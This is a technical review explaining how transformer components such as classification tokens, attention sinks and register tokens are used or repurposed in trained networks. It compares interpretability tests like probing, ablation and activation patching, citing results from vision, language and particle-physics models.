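# Network components that go unused or take on another job: classification tokens, attention sinks, registers and early attention

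## What are these components, and what was each added to do?

Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language and image models. Their designers give some parts a specific job. For example, one extra position in the input is there to collect a summary of all the others for the final classifier. Training adjusts all the network's weights together based only on the quality of the output, so nothing ties a part to its intended job. Researchers often find that such a part of a trained network is unused, active only in the last layers, or doing a different job.

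In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small particle-physics network, with about 1.3 million parameters, to distinguish the sprays of particles left by decaying top quarks from more ordinary sprays. Four layers relate the particles to one another, and two more combine the results into a single summary vector. At each depth, Rai and Ganguly fitted a probe, a small classifier that predicts the type of spray from the network's internal vectors. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random top-quark spray above a random ordinary one (guessing gives 0.5). The AUC was 0.971 after the first particle layer and 0.977 after the fourth, then 0.976 and 0.978 after the two summary layers. The summary layers therefore added almost no readable information about the type of spray. They mostly converted a signal that was already there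 into the form that the final classifier uses.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. In a text model, a token is a word or part of one. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the design to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches, for instance 16 pixels on a side, and treats each patch as a token. Designers can also add tokens that don't correspond to any part of the input, and several of the components covered here are tokens of this kind.

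Each token has a vector of between a few hundred and tens of thousands of numbers. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them, so the vector at any depth is the sum of its starting value and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that layers write to and later layers read from. The stream does no processing itself, and information stays in it unless a later layer removes it. This is part of why a component can go unused without breaking anything. If a layer adds nothing useful at some token, the stream still carries the earlier results to later layers.

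### One attention head

A typical layer has two parts. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, while attention moves information between tokens. Attention uses several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, with eight heads in each attention layer of the base model.

From the vector at token *i*, a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query at token *i* with the key at every token *j*, and the comparison decides how much of each value to bring over:

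$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The left-hand expression is the softmax, which turns raw scores into weights. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from growing so large that training slows down. The right-hand expression multiplies the weighted sum of the values by another learned matrix, $W_O$. The result, $h_i$, is added to the residual stream at token *i*. When $a_{ij}$ is large, token *i* "attends to" token *j*.

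For any token *i*, the weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one, and since an exponential is never zero, no visible token gets a weight of exactly zero. A head therefore has no direct way to attend to nothing. Suppose none of ten visible tokens holds anything relevant and all ten scores are equal. Each token then gets a weight of 0.1, and the head adds the average of ten irrelevant values to the stream. The head can most easily add almost nothing (a no-op) by putting most of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

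In the formula, the queries and keys determine which tokens a head reads from, while the values and $W_O$ determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate operations. A large attention weight on a token therefore doesn't prove that much information came from it.

### Causal and bidirectional attention

The translation model of Vaswani and colleagues has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. Every token in the encoder can attend to every other, but a token in the decoder can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because otherwise the network could look up the word it is learning to predict. A mask enforces this by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a weight of zero.

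Later models mostly kept either the encoder or the decoder of the original transformer. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a bidirectional text model, in which every token can attend to the whole input. The Vision Transformer is also bidirectional. The GPT models and most of today's chat models are causal, meaning each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

Whether a model is bidirectional or causal determines which positions can do which jobs. In a bidirectional model, a summary token can go anywhere. In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of one in every head, so its vector is the same whatever text follows and it can't summarise that text. However, it is the only token that all the others can attend to. The last token is the only one that can draw on the entire text, but no other token can attend to it.

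### What the designers had in mind

The classification token, [CLS], comes from BERT. Devlin and colleagues put it at the front of every input and used its final vector as the "aggregate sequence representation" for classification tasks. During pre-training, that vector was used only to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source text or came from elsewhere in the corpus. They warn in a footnote that the vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model has been trained further on a specific task.

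Dosovitskiy and colleagues adopted the classification token for images. They prepend one learned vector to the patches and attach the classifier to its state after the last layer. The usual alternative, average pooling, skips the extra token and averages the patches' final vectors. According to *Vision-LSTM* (Alkin, Beck and colleagues, 2024), the choice in Vision Transformers is typically just a setting to tune, and both versions perform about equally well. But Vision Mamba, an image model that replaces attention with a different mechanism, loses much of its accuracy unless its classification token is in the middle of the sequence.

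In the standard design for images, the classification token is supposed to summarise the picture and each patch is supposed to describe its own part of it, yet both go through the same weights in every layer. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, called these two contradictory objectives and left the classification token out of most of the network. The patches first attend to one another in most of the layers. A few "class attention" layers, typically two, then update only the classification token and leave the patch vectors unchanged. *Particle Transformer for Jet Tagging* (2022) adopted this arrangement for particles, which is why the physics classifier has two gathering layers.

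Networks that use the same weights for classification and patch tokens seem to learn to separate the two partially during training. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured how similar the classification token's vector is to the patch vectors at each step in the network. In all the pre-trained models they compared, the normalisation step just before attention, which rescales each vector, made the two less similar. Giving each kind of token its own weights in the normalisation layers and some early projections raised scores for labelling images region by region by up to 2.2 points. This suggests that sharing weights makes the patch vectors less useful, though it hardly affected classification.

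BERT has a second special token, the separator [SEP], which marks the boundary between two passages such as a question and its answer. It is partly redundant, since BERT also adds a learned vector to every token to show which passage it belongs to. Causal models often have a start marker, whose only stated purpose is to open the text. But Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, point out that the makers of Llama-2 added the marker to each paragraph before cutting the training text into chunks, so the first position in a training example mostly held an arbitrary token.

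Register tokens are the most recent addition and the only one designed in response to something researchers had found inside trained networks. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) observed that large image models use a few background patches, around 2% of the tokens, to store information about the whole image. The vectors at these patches grow to roughly ten times the usual length. Registers are meant to store that information instead. They are learned tokens that join the sequence alongside the patches, pass through all the layers, and are discarded at the end, so neither the classifier nor any other user of the model reads them. The idea goes back to the Memory Transformer, a 2020 translation model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes registers as dedicated computational units that spare the network from using redundant patches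 for its internal work.

Unlike the other components, attention in the early layers was not given a job of its own. Vaswani and colleagues argued for attention in general because it links any two positions in a single step, and short paths make long-range relations easier to learn. A recurrent network, which reads its input in order, needs more steps as the distance grows. Their model stacks identical layers, so the first layer has the same machinery as the last. The Vision Transformer inherited this design. Each layer of a convolutional network, the older standard for images, covers only a small neighbourhood, whereas even the first attention layer of a Vision Transformer can exchange information across the whole picture, though it doesn't have to. The network must learn from scratch which patches lie next to each other.

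### Attention sinks, which nobody designed

An attention sink is a token that receives a great deal of attention regardless of its meaning. Xiao and colleagues named the phenomenon after finding that causal language models direct a surprisingly large share of their attention to the first few tokens of a text. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the model still attended to those positions heavily and predicted text almost as well as before. They argue that because the softmax makes attention weights sum to one, attention that a head has no use for must still go to some token, and the first tokens are convenient because every later token can attend to them. The first tokens took on this role during training rather than by design, although some researchers have since added tokens specifically to fill it.

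Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, reviewed more than 200 studies and found sinks in every major family of transformer. They define a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. In BERT and its relatives, the sinks are [SEP] and [CLS], which designers had added for other purposes. In causal language models they are the first tokens and some delimiters, and in image models they are background patches. The "little information" part of the definition needs some care, because a patch of blue sky may reveal little about the picture while the vector that a trained network builds at that position holds a good deal, as happens with the patches that Darcet and colleagues studied.

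### Four findings about a part

When researchers compare what a part does with what it was for, their results fall into four kinds.

- *Idle*: removing the part costs nothing. Alkin and colleagues came close to this with Vision-LSTM, an image model that is not a transformer, where classification tokens at both ends of the sequence gave 73.5% accuracy, against 73.7% for reading the first and last patches instead.
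- *Placeholder*: the part must be present, but what it holds about the particular input does not matter. In the tests of *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026), image models did much worse with zeros in place of their register vectors and about as well as before with plausible substitutes, such as an average.
- *Late*: the part matters only in the last layers. Touvron and colleagues got better accuracy when the classification token entered the network near the end.
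- *Repurposed*: the content of the part serves another job, like the background patches that store information about the whole image.

Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. Alkin and colleagues and Touvron and colleagues each compared separately trained networks with different designs. Such a comparison shows that a network can do without the part, or without it in the early layers, but not that a network trained with the part ignores it. Testing that requires changing the part inside the trained network, as the register tests did. Their results depended on the kind of change, and using only zeros would have made the registers' content look essential. The classification token's content clearly did matter, because accuracy fell to 0.1% when the same study replaced the token with an average, no better than with zeros.

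Researchers sometimes say that a network "bypasses" a part, and the word fits the first three findings to different degrees. A network bypasses an idle part entirely. It bypasses the content of a placeholder but still needs something in that position. It bypasses a late part's work in the early layers but relies on its work in the later ones. A network does not bypass a repurposed part, because it depends on that part for work the designer did not plan. Each finding has been shown only for the use in which it was tested. The register result, for instance, comes from models with frozen weights, and whether registers carry useful content after further training for a new task is still an open question.

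## How can one tell whether a network uses a component?

A component can hold information that nothing else in the network acts on, so examining its contents is not enough to show that the network uses it. Researchers commonly use six tests, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. The first three only observe a running network: reading the attention weights, multiplying each weight by the size of the value it carries, and fitting probes. The other three change something inside the network and measure how the output responds: zero ablation, replacement ablation and activation patching.

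### Attention weights and the size of what they move

The easiest test is to look at the attention weights. A large weight shows which token a head read from, but the head passes on little information if that token's value vector is close to zero. A small weight doesn't rule out influence, because a weight of 0.02 on a value vector fifty times the usual length contributes as much as a weight of 1 on an ordinary one. Information can also travel between two tokens through a third.

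In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) corrected for value size by measuring the length of each token's contribution, $\lVert a_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value and $W_O$ the head's output matrix. They applied the measure to BERT, whose heads put very large weights on the separator [SEP]. Clark and colleagues had guessed in 2019 that these heads were performing a no-op, since changing those weights did not affect BERT's word predictions. Across 992 Wikipedia passages, Kobayashi and colleagues found that [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation generally contributed little despite their large weights. For [SEP], the weight and the length of the transformed value had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the transformed value tended to be shorter when the token received more attention. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS]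 and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

A large contribution shows that a head wrote something substantial into the residual stream, but later layers may not use it, and two heads can write vectors that cancel. When the contribution is small, the head took little from the token, though the model may still depend on that token. For example, if a head puts spare attention on [SEP], deleting [SEP] shifts that attention to tokens whose value vectors are not small.

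### Probes

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract some property from the network's vectors, but not that the network uses that property.

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels, which the network cannot have encoded. Accuracy on the random labels measures what the probe can memorise. The gap between the two accuracies, which they call selectivity, better indicates what the network's vectors contain. One of their probes, applied to the second layer of ELMo, an older language model, identified parts of speech about as accurately as a probe applied to a random representation, but its selectivity was much higher. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the property. *Understanding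 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

A probe may correctly detect a property that no later layer uses. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials that a language model got wrong, 37 times the rate of chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe that detects true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. The experimenters used a separately trained network to split the model's vectors into features, which are directions that often match single concepts. They ranked the features by how much the probe relied on them and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped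 up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

A failed probe is even less informative. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a negative result as weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear classifier could not find the property where the experimenter looked. The logit lens, which applies the network's own final classifier to earlier vectors, has the same weakness, since those vectors may hold the information in a form that does not suit the classifier.

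### Zero ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. A large drop in performance shows that later layers do badly with zeros in that position, but they may not need the information that was there. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to a trained network. There is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage caused by replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of any information the output held about the current input, and only this loss measures what the component was contributing. Spoofing is the harm done by the substitute output, which can make the network treat the input like a different one or can clash with other components' outputs, producing a combination that never occurred in training.

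They also found a way to reduce the spoofing, which is to replace the part's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the output is fixed at $a$ for every input. Zero ablation gives $g(0)$, and replacing the output with its mean gives $g$ at the mean. Substituting the part's output on a random other input gives an average of $g$ over many values, which cannot be lower than the minimum of $g$. The constant that minimises $g$ therefore does the least damage of any substitute that doesn't depend on the input. All these substitutes remove all the information the output carries about the input, so any damage beyond the minimum must come from spoofing.

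The extra damage is large. Li and Janson tested the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as using a value from another input. On those figures, about nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation was an artefact of using zeros.

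Zeroing a component can also understate its importance. Before a transformer produces its output, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's contribution usually shortens the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that zeroing one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small model, sometimes raised the score of the correct next word even though the head had been supporting that word.

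### Replacement ablation and the register study

Replacement ablation substitutes a realistic value for the component's own, instead of an unnatural zero. If performance then falls, the network was using something specific to the input, but if it holds, the network did not need the component's content for that task. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado ran both kinds of ablation on register tokens and got opposite results.

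They studied DINOv2 with registers and DINOv3, image models trained on unlabelled pictures. The small versions have about 21 million parameters, twelve layers and four registers. The team kept the networks' weights frozen and scored their final vectors on several tasks. For classification, a linear classifier used the classification token to choose among 1,000 categories. For correspondence, the team matched patches between two versions of an image. For segmentation, a linear classifier labelled each patch, and the score measured how well the labelled regions overlapped with the true ones.

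The team then overwrote the registers after every layer in four ways: with zeros, with their average at that layer over 5,000 images, with random noise with the same mean and variance, and with registers from other images, reshuffled at each layer. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Registers | Classification, DINOv2 | Classification, DINOv3 | Correspondence, DINOv2 | Correspondence, DINOv3 | Segmentation, DINOv2 | Segmentation, DINOv3 |
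|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 78.9 | 71.3 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 25.4 | 64.3 | 57.8 | 61.7 | 47.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 78.8 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| Matched noise | 67.0 | 62.0 | 68.7 | 78.7 | 71.5 | 78.6 |
| Other images' registers | 67.8 | 62.0 | 68.5 | 78.6 | 71.2 | 78.6 |

Replacing the contents of DINOv3's registers with any realistic substitute leaves every score within about one point of the original, but setting them to zero lowers classification by 36.6 points. Zeroing alone would therefore overstate how much DINOv3 depends on what its registers hold. The zeros lower the score by disrupting the rest of the network. At the last layer, zeroing changed the pattern of attention 177 times as much as substituting the average did, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

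Two controls make the result more convincing. Zeroing four random patches instead of the four registers lowered accuracy by at most one point, so the small models tolerate zeros in ordinary positions. Replacing the classification token with its average made accuracy collapse, which shows that the method detects content that matters. The pattern also held in models four times the size.

The study also shows that weaker tests, such as attention weights and probes, can mislead. In the last layer of DINOv3, the classification token directs 29.1% of its attention to the registers, and probes can predict the image's category from individual registers. Both results would have suggested that the registers' content was important for classification.

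In DINOv3, the realistic substitutes hardly altered the patch vectors, which kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with the originals (1 means the same direction). The network may not use what its registers hold about each image, or the registers may hold little that differs between images. Zeroing also doesn't prove that the models need registers at all. A zeroed register stays in the sequence and still takes a share of the attention, so the damage may come from the abnormal vector rather than the loss of the normal one. Deleting the tokens from the sequence would be a cleaner test.

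### A channel that zeroing made look unnecessary

Replacing registers with zeros overstated their importance, but in another network the same test hid a component's use. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built a small language model from four modules that can exchange information only through a shared channel, the workspace. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine a fact from each.

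In one experiment, researchers added a bypass, a learned direct connection between the two reading modules. During training they zeroed the workspace on a random half of the examples, so the model had only the bypass on those examples. They trained two such models and gave each 512 questions. The table shows how many each answered correctly when they zeroed a route or replaced its content with content from another input.

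| Intervention | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 364 | 363 |
| Workspace zeroed | 342 | 357 |
| Workspace replaced | 268 | 279 |
| Bypass zeroed | 363 | 366 |
| Bypass replaced | 240 | 304 |
| Both zeroed | 120 | 147 |
| Both replaced | 109 | 124 |

With the workspace zeroed, one model lost 22 correct answers and the other lost 6. The paper's main text gives these losses out of 512 questions, but the models originally got only 364 and 363 right, so they lost 6% and 2% of their correct answers. With the workspace's content replaced instead, they lost 96 and 84 correct answers, or 26% and 23%.

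The difference comes from training. These models were trained with a zeroed workspace on half of their examples and learned to handle zeros specifically, whereas the register models were never trained with a zeroed register. The damage from zeroing a component therefore depends partly on how often it was zeroed in training, which has little to do with how much the network normally uses it.

Replacement has its own bias, because a message from another input can mislead the module that receives it. In related models without a bypass, He and Wu tried the same replacement on questions that one module could answer from its own facts, without a message. Replacing the message with zeros or an average made little difference on these questions, but replacing it with one from another input made the models lose up to 76 answers in a run. Some of the 96 and 84 lost answers may therefore be due to misleading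 messages rather than missing information. Still, a message can mislead a module only if the module uses it. The replacement result is therefore good evidence that the models used the workspace, but weaker evidence that they needed it.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a vector from one run of the network into another and checks whether the output shifts towards that of the first run. It resembles replacing a vector with its value on another input, but the experimenter chooses two inputs that differ in one known respect and can therefore predict how the answer should change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of copying. Copying from an intact input into a corrupted one shows which vectors are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying the other way shows which are necessary for it.

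He and Wu chose their inputs so that the patch would also show how the receiving module uses the message. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is at the hospital. In the second input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They copied the message of the module that tracks who holds what from the second input into the first. If the receiving module doesn't use the message, the answer stays "room". If the message already contains the answer and the receiving module only passes it on, the answer becomes "kitchen". If the receiving module takes the name Bill from the message and looks up his location among its own facts, as the designers intended, the answer is "hospital".

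In the models with a bypass, this patch moved 76 and 134 of the 512 outputs to the "hospital" type of answer, while random noise of the same size moved only 3 and 2. So the models were using the workspace as intended, even though zeroing it had made it look nearly unnecessary.

An ordinary patch would not have revealed the division of work. He and Wu trained two more models with the same architecture but different training data. Both answered nearly every question, and both failed without the workspace. When the patch came from an input for which passing on and looking up give the same answer, both models' answers matched the patch every time. Patches from inputs that separate the three possibilities showed that one model passed on finished answers in 511 of 512 cases, while the other looked the answers up in all 512.

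#### The counting study

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied patches and probes to the same network. They trained a twelve-layer Vision Transformer to count black squares and rectangles on 1,000 artificial images, each containing one to ten objects. The network reached 100% accuracy. Each object filled whole image patches, so they knew exactly which tokens showed an object.

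Their basic pair was an image with two objects, A and B, and the same image without B. At each layer, they copied one token's vector at a time from one image to the other and checked whether the predicted count changed between one and two. They also trained probes to read the count from the classification token, from object patches and from background patches.

Probes could read the count from the classification token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token there did not change the answer. The output followed the patch only when it was applied in the final layers.

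The object patches showed the reverse. Object A appears in both images, and its patch looks the same in each. But copying A's middle-layer vector from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the answer from one to two, and the opposite copy changed it from two to one. These vectors therefore carried some information about the total, although probes predicted the count from them poorly. In the final layers, probes could predict the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' vectors between images no longer had an effect.

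Tests with more objects suggest that the middle-layer probes did poorly because the vectors moved the count in the right direction without specifying it exactly. Huang and Chang took an image with one rectangle and copied in the rectangle's vector from an image with four objects. This raised the answer to two at the seventh to ninth layers. Copying the vector of one of the squares as well raised it to three at the seventh and eighth layers, but no combination with two squares raised it to four.

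Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention in the middle layers may still be moving count information from the image patches into the classification token, so whatever an experimenter puts into that token soon gets mixed with new information from the unaltered patches. If so, later layers may use the token's middle-layer content even though the intervention failed, because information from the patches can outweigh it. Replacing the token's content and then blocking it from reading the patches would show whether later layers ignore that content or the patches outweigh it. The experiment does establish that the token's content cannot determine the answer by itself until late in the network. The evidence comes from a single trained model and 20 pairs of simple images, so the exact layers may differ in other models.

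#### What can go wrong with a patch

A successful patch is the best evidence of use among the six tests, but it depends on the experimenter's choices. Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that conclusions about the same model could change with how the input was corrupted and how the output was scored. A vector that is natural in one run can also be unnatural in another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common intervention methods all produced internal states outside the network's usual range, even when the output behaved as predicted.

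### Backup routes

All three interventions can make a part look idle when another part takes over its job. For example, the models with a bypass lost at most 22 answers when the workspace was zeroed and at most one when the bypass was zeroed, but they lost 244 and 216 when both were zeroed. Someone who tested the routes one at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) relates this to an old problem for theories of causation based on what would have happened without the cause. When two causes are each sufficient, removing only one leaves the effect unchanged, so neither seems to have caused it. In a related case, called preemption, one cause acts and a second would have acted if the first had not.

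Trained language models have backups of this kind without anyone building them in. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small. When the model is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help it write "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the right name scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and that removing the three heads lowers this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

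Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part while the main part is in place, with the same activity, the same influence on the output and the same effect when removed. They therefore remove each candidate twice, once with the main part present and once without it, and measure how much the effect grows. On the GPT-2 task, this identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The test works only if the experimenter removes the right main part. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage, but the AUC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

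Backups also occur in larger models and other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a model with seven billion parameters and saw a later attention layer increase its contribution. This was surprising because the model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. Rushing and Nanda found compensation in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between texts. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to the normalisation step, which amplifies whatever remains after the removal.

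The newest account disputes that backups switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, weakened the main signal gradually in four language models that were judging whether statements were true. They write the contribution of a later unit $r$ as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the main signal: 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A spare that switches on would stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 units they tested had a reliable slope, and straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between. In 52 of the 68 the slope $\gamma_r$ was negative, so the unit's support for the correct answer grew as the main signal weakened. Many such units push against the main signal even in the intact model, and what looks like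 repair is the easing of that push.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, perfectly dormant backups may be rare, and measurements on the intact model could show that many backups counteract the main part. Their account also implies that replacing a part's output with zeros, averages or values from other inputs weakens the signal by different and uncontrolled amounts, so the resulting losses are not directly comparable. On either account, removing one part on its own can understate how much it normally contributes.

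Removing added tokens one at a time can understate how much a network uses them as a group. In the larger DINOv3 model, zeroing any single register lowered classification accuracy by at most 1.7 points, while zeroing all four lowered it by 36.5.

### A sequence of tests

The following order separates the four findings for a given task.

1. Replace the part's content at every layer, once with its average and once with values from other inputs. If performance holds both times, the part is idle or a placeholder. If it falls, the content probably matters.
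2. If performance held, remove the part altogether. For a token, this means deleting it from the sequence, not zeroing it. A loss points to a placeholder, and no loss suggests that the part is idle.
3. Before calling the part idle, remove it again together with other parts that could do the same job. If the loss is greater than those other parts cause without it, the part was a working route or a backup.
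4. If the content matters, patch the part one layer at a time. If the output follows only in the last layers, the part is late, unless other tokens are overriding the earlier patches.
5. To find out whether the part is repurposed, patch it from an input for which the intended job and the suspected one predict different answers.

One part of a network may use a component that another part ignores. In two models trained by He and Wu, a single module could read all the facts. Replacing the message that the modules received from the workspace changed none of 2,048 outputs, so the workspace was idle as a channel between modules. But the output layer could also read the workspace, and zeroing it there reduced the number of correct answers by 405.

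## Does the classification token gather the information it was added to gather?

In image models, the classification token does gather a summary of the picture, but mostly in the last layers. A classifier usually does about as well using the average of the patch tokens instead.

The two ways of producing a summary are closely related. Averaging gives each of $N$ patches the weight $1/N$. A classification token takes a weighted sum in which the weights depend on the content:

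$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j z_j, \qquad \text{token's update} = W_O \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the final vector of patch $j$, and $a_j$ is the token's attention to it. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) treats the classification token as one of several pooling methods. The token differs from the paper's own attention-based method mainly in the choice of query. If the token's query matched every patch equally well, its update would be a plain average of the patches' values. The token's potential advantage at the output is therefore that it can give more weight to the relevant patches. A standard token is also present in every layer, so it could build its summary gradually.

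### Averaging the patches does about as well

Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, trained DeiT-Ti, a small Vision Transformer, once with a classification token and once with average pooling instead. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, was 72.2% with the token and 72.4% without it. On images whose pixels had been changed slightly to mislead the model, accuracy was 22.3% with the token and 28.4% without it.

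Mao and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because it treats all locations alike, so the result depends less on where an object appears. This can only be part of the explanation, because the network still adds position information to every patch before the first layer.

Touvron and colleagues got a similar result with a larger model, DeiT-Small, which scored 79.9% with the token and 80.3% with averaging. They add that averaging may work less well when a model is applied to a new task. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021), models trained each way also performed about equally well, as long as the classifier used the same summary as in training.

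However, removing the token changes what the patches do. Raghu and colleagues compared each patch's final vector with the original image at every location. In models with a classification token, the vectors of interior patches most resembled the image at their own location. This match was much weaker in models trained to average the patch vectors instead. In the last layer of an averaging model, a probe could predict the image's category from a single patch about as well as from all the patches together, whereas probes on single patches did poorly in a model with a token.

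Without a classification token, training pushes every patch's representation towards encoding the whole image. The token lets each representation keep encoding its own part of the image. This matters for tasks such as outlining objects, but classification accuracy does not measure the benefit.

Some current systems use both summaries. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) gives the classifier the classification token's final vector joined to the average of the patches. One of the models it covers, SigLIP 2, has no classification token and instead summarises the patches with a separate attention layer at the end, much like the class-attention layers of Touvron and colleagues.

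### When the token fills up

If the token needed all the layers to build its summary, adding it late should lower accuracy. Touvron and colleagues tested this by training versions of the twelve-layer DeiT-Small that added the token to the patches at different depths.

| Where the token joins | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before the first layer (standard) | 79.9 |
| After layer 2 | 80.0 |
| After layer 4 | 80.0 |
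| After layer 8 | 80.0 |
| After layer 10 | 80.5 |
| After layer 11 | 80.3 |
| No token, patches averaged | 80.3 |

A classification token added for only the last two layers gave slightly better accuracy than one present from the start. Touvron and colleagues think this is because the late token left attention between the patches undisturbed in the first ten layers. The differences are small, so it is safer to conclude that including the token in those ten layers did not improve accuracy.

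They then replaced the last layers with class-attention layers, which update only the token. A network with ten ordinary layers and two class-attention layers scored 80.3%, the same as averaging. One with twelve ordinary layers and two class-attention layers scored 80.8%, but had 26 million parameters instead of 22 million. Classification therefore doesn't require information to pass from the token back to the patches.

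In these networks, the classification token could gather information only in the late layers, whereas in a standard network it can do so at any layer. Raghu and colleagues studied standard networks by comparing the length of the update that each layer adds to a token with the length of the vector already in the residual stream. In the first half of the network, the updates were relatively small for the classification token and large for the patches. In the second half, this pattern reversed. Most of the late change to the classification token came from the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately, so the late layers both gather the token's content and rework it.

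A small update can still carry useful information. The classification token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so everything in it that distinguishes one image from another must come from the updates. This helps explain another of their results. Probes trained on only ten labelled images per category did as well with the average of all tokens as with the classification token until the last several layers, where accuracy from the average levelled off and the classification token gave better accuracy.

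In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found that the classification token gathers category information even later in CLIP ViT-L/14, a 24-layer model trained to match images with captions. At each layer, they trained probes to predict ImageNet categories from either the classification token or the average of the ordinary patches, which excluded high-norm patches and the patches that can take their place. Probes on the token did worse than probes on the average in the middle layers, but better in the final ones.

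The comparison somewhat favours the patches, because averaging a couple of hundred vectors cancels noise that remains in a single vector. The gap in the middle layers may therefore make the token seem to have collected less information than it has. But the token's lead at the end is more convincing because it occurs despite the patches' advantage.

To make the classification token attend less to high-norm patches and their potential substitutes, Lu and colleagues also replaced those patches' vectors in the network's final layers with the vectors of nearby ordinary patches. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.96% to 76.26%. When the model had to find the picture that matched a caption, its first choice was right 37.5% of the time, up from 35.3%. These gains suggest that the token still takes information from the patches in the final layers. In DINOv2, classification accuracy stayed at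 78.62% after the same change.

Two other results fit this timing. *HERO* (2025) found that the token's attention patterns in CLIP ViT-L fall into two groups, roughly the first twelve layers and the last twelve. In Huang and Chang's counting study, patching the token changed the answer only when done in the final layers.

### A particle classifier whose last layers convert the signal

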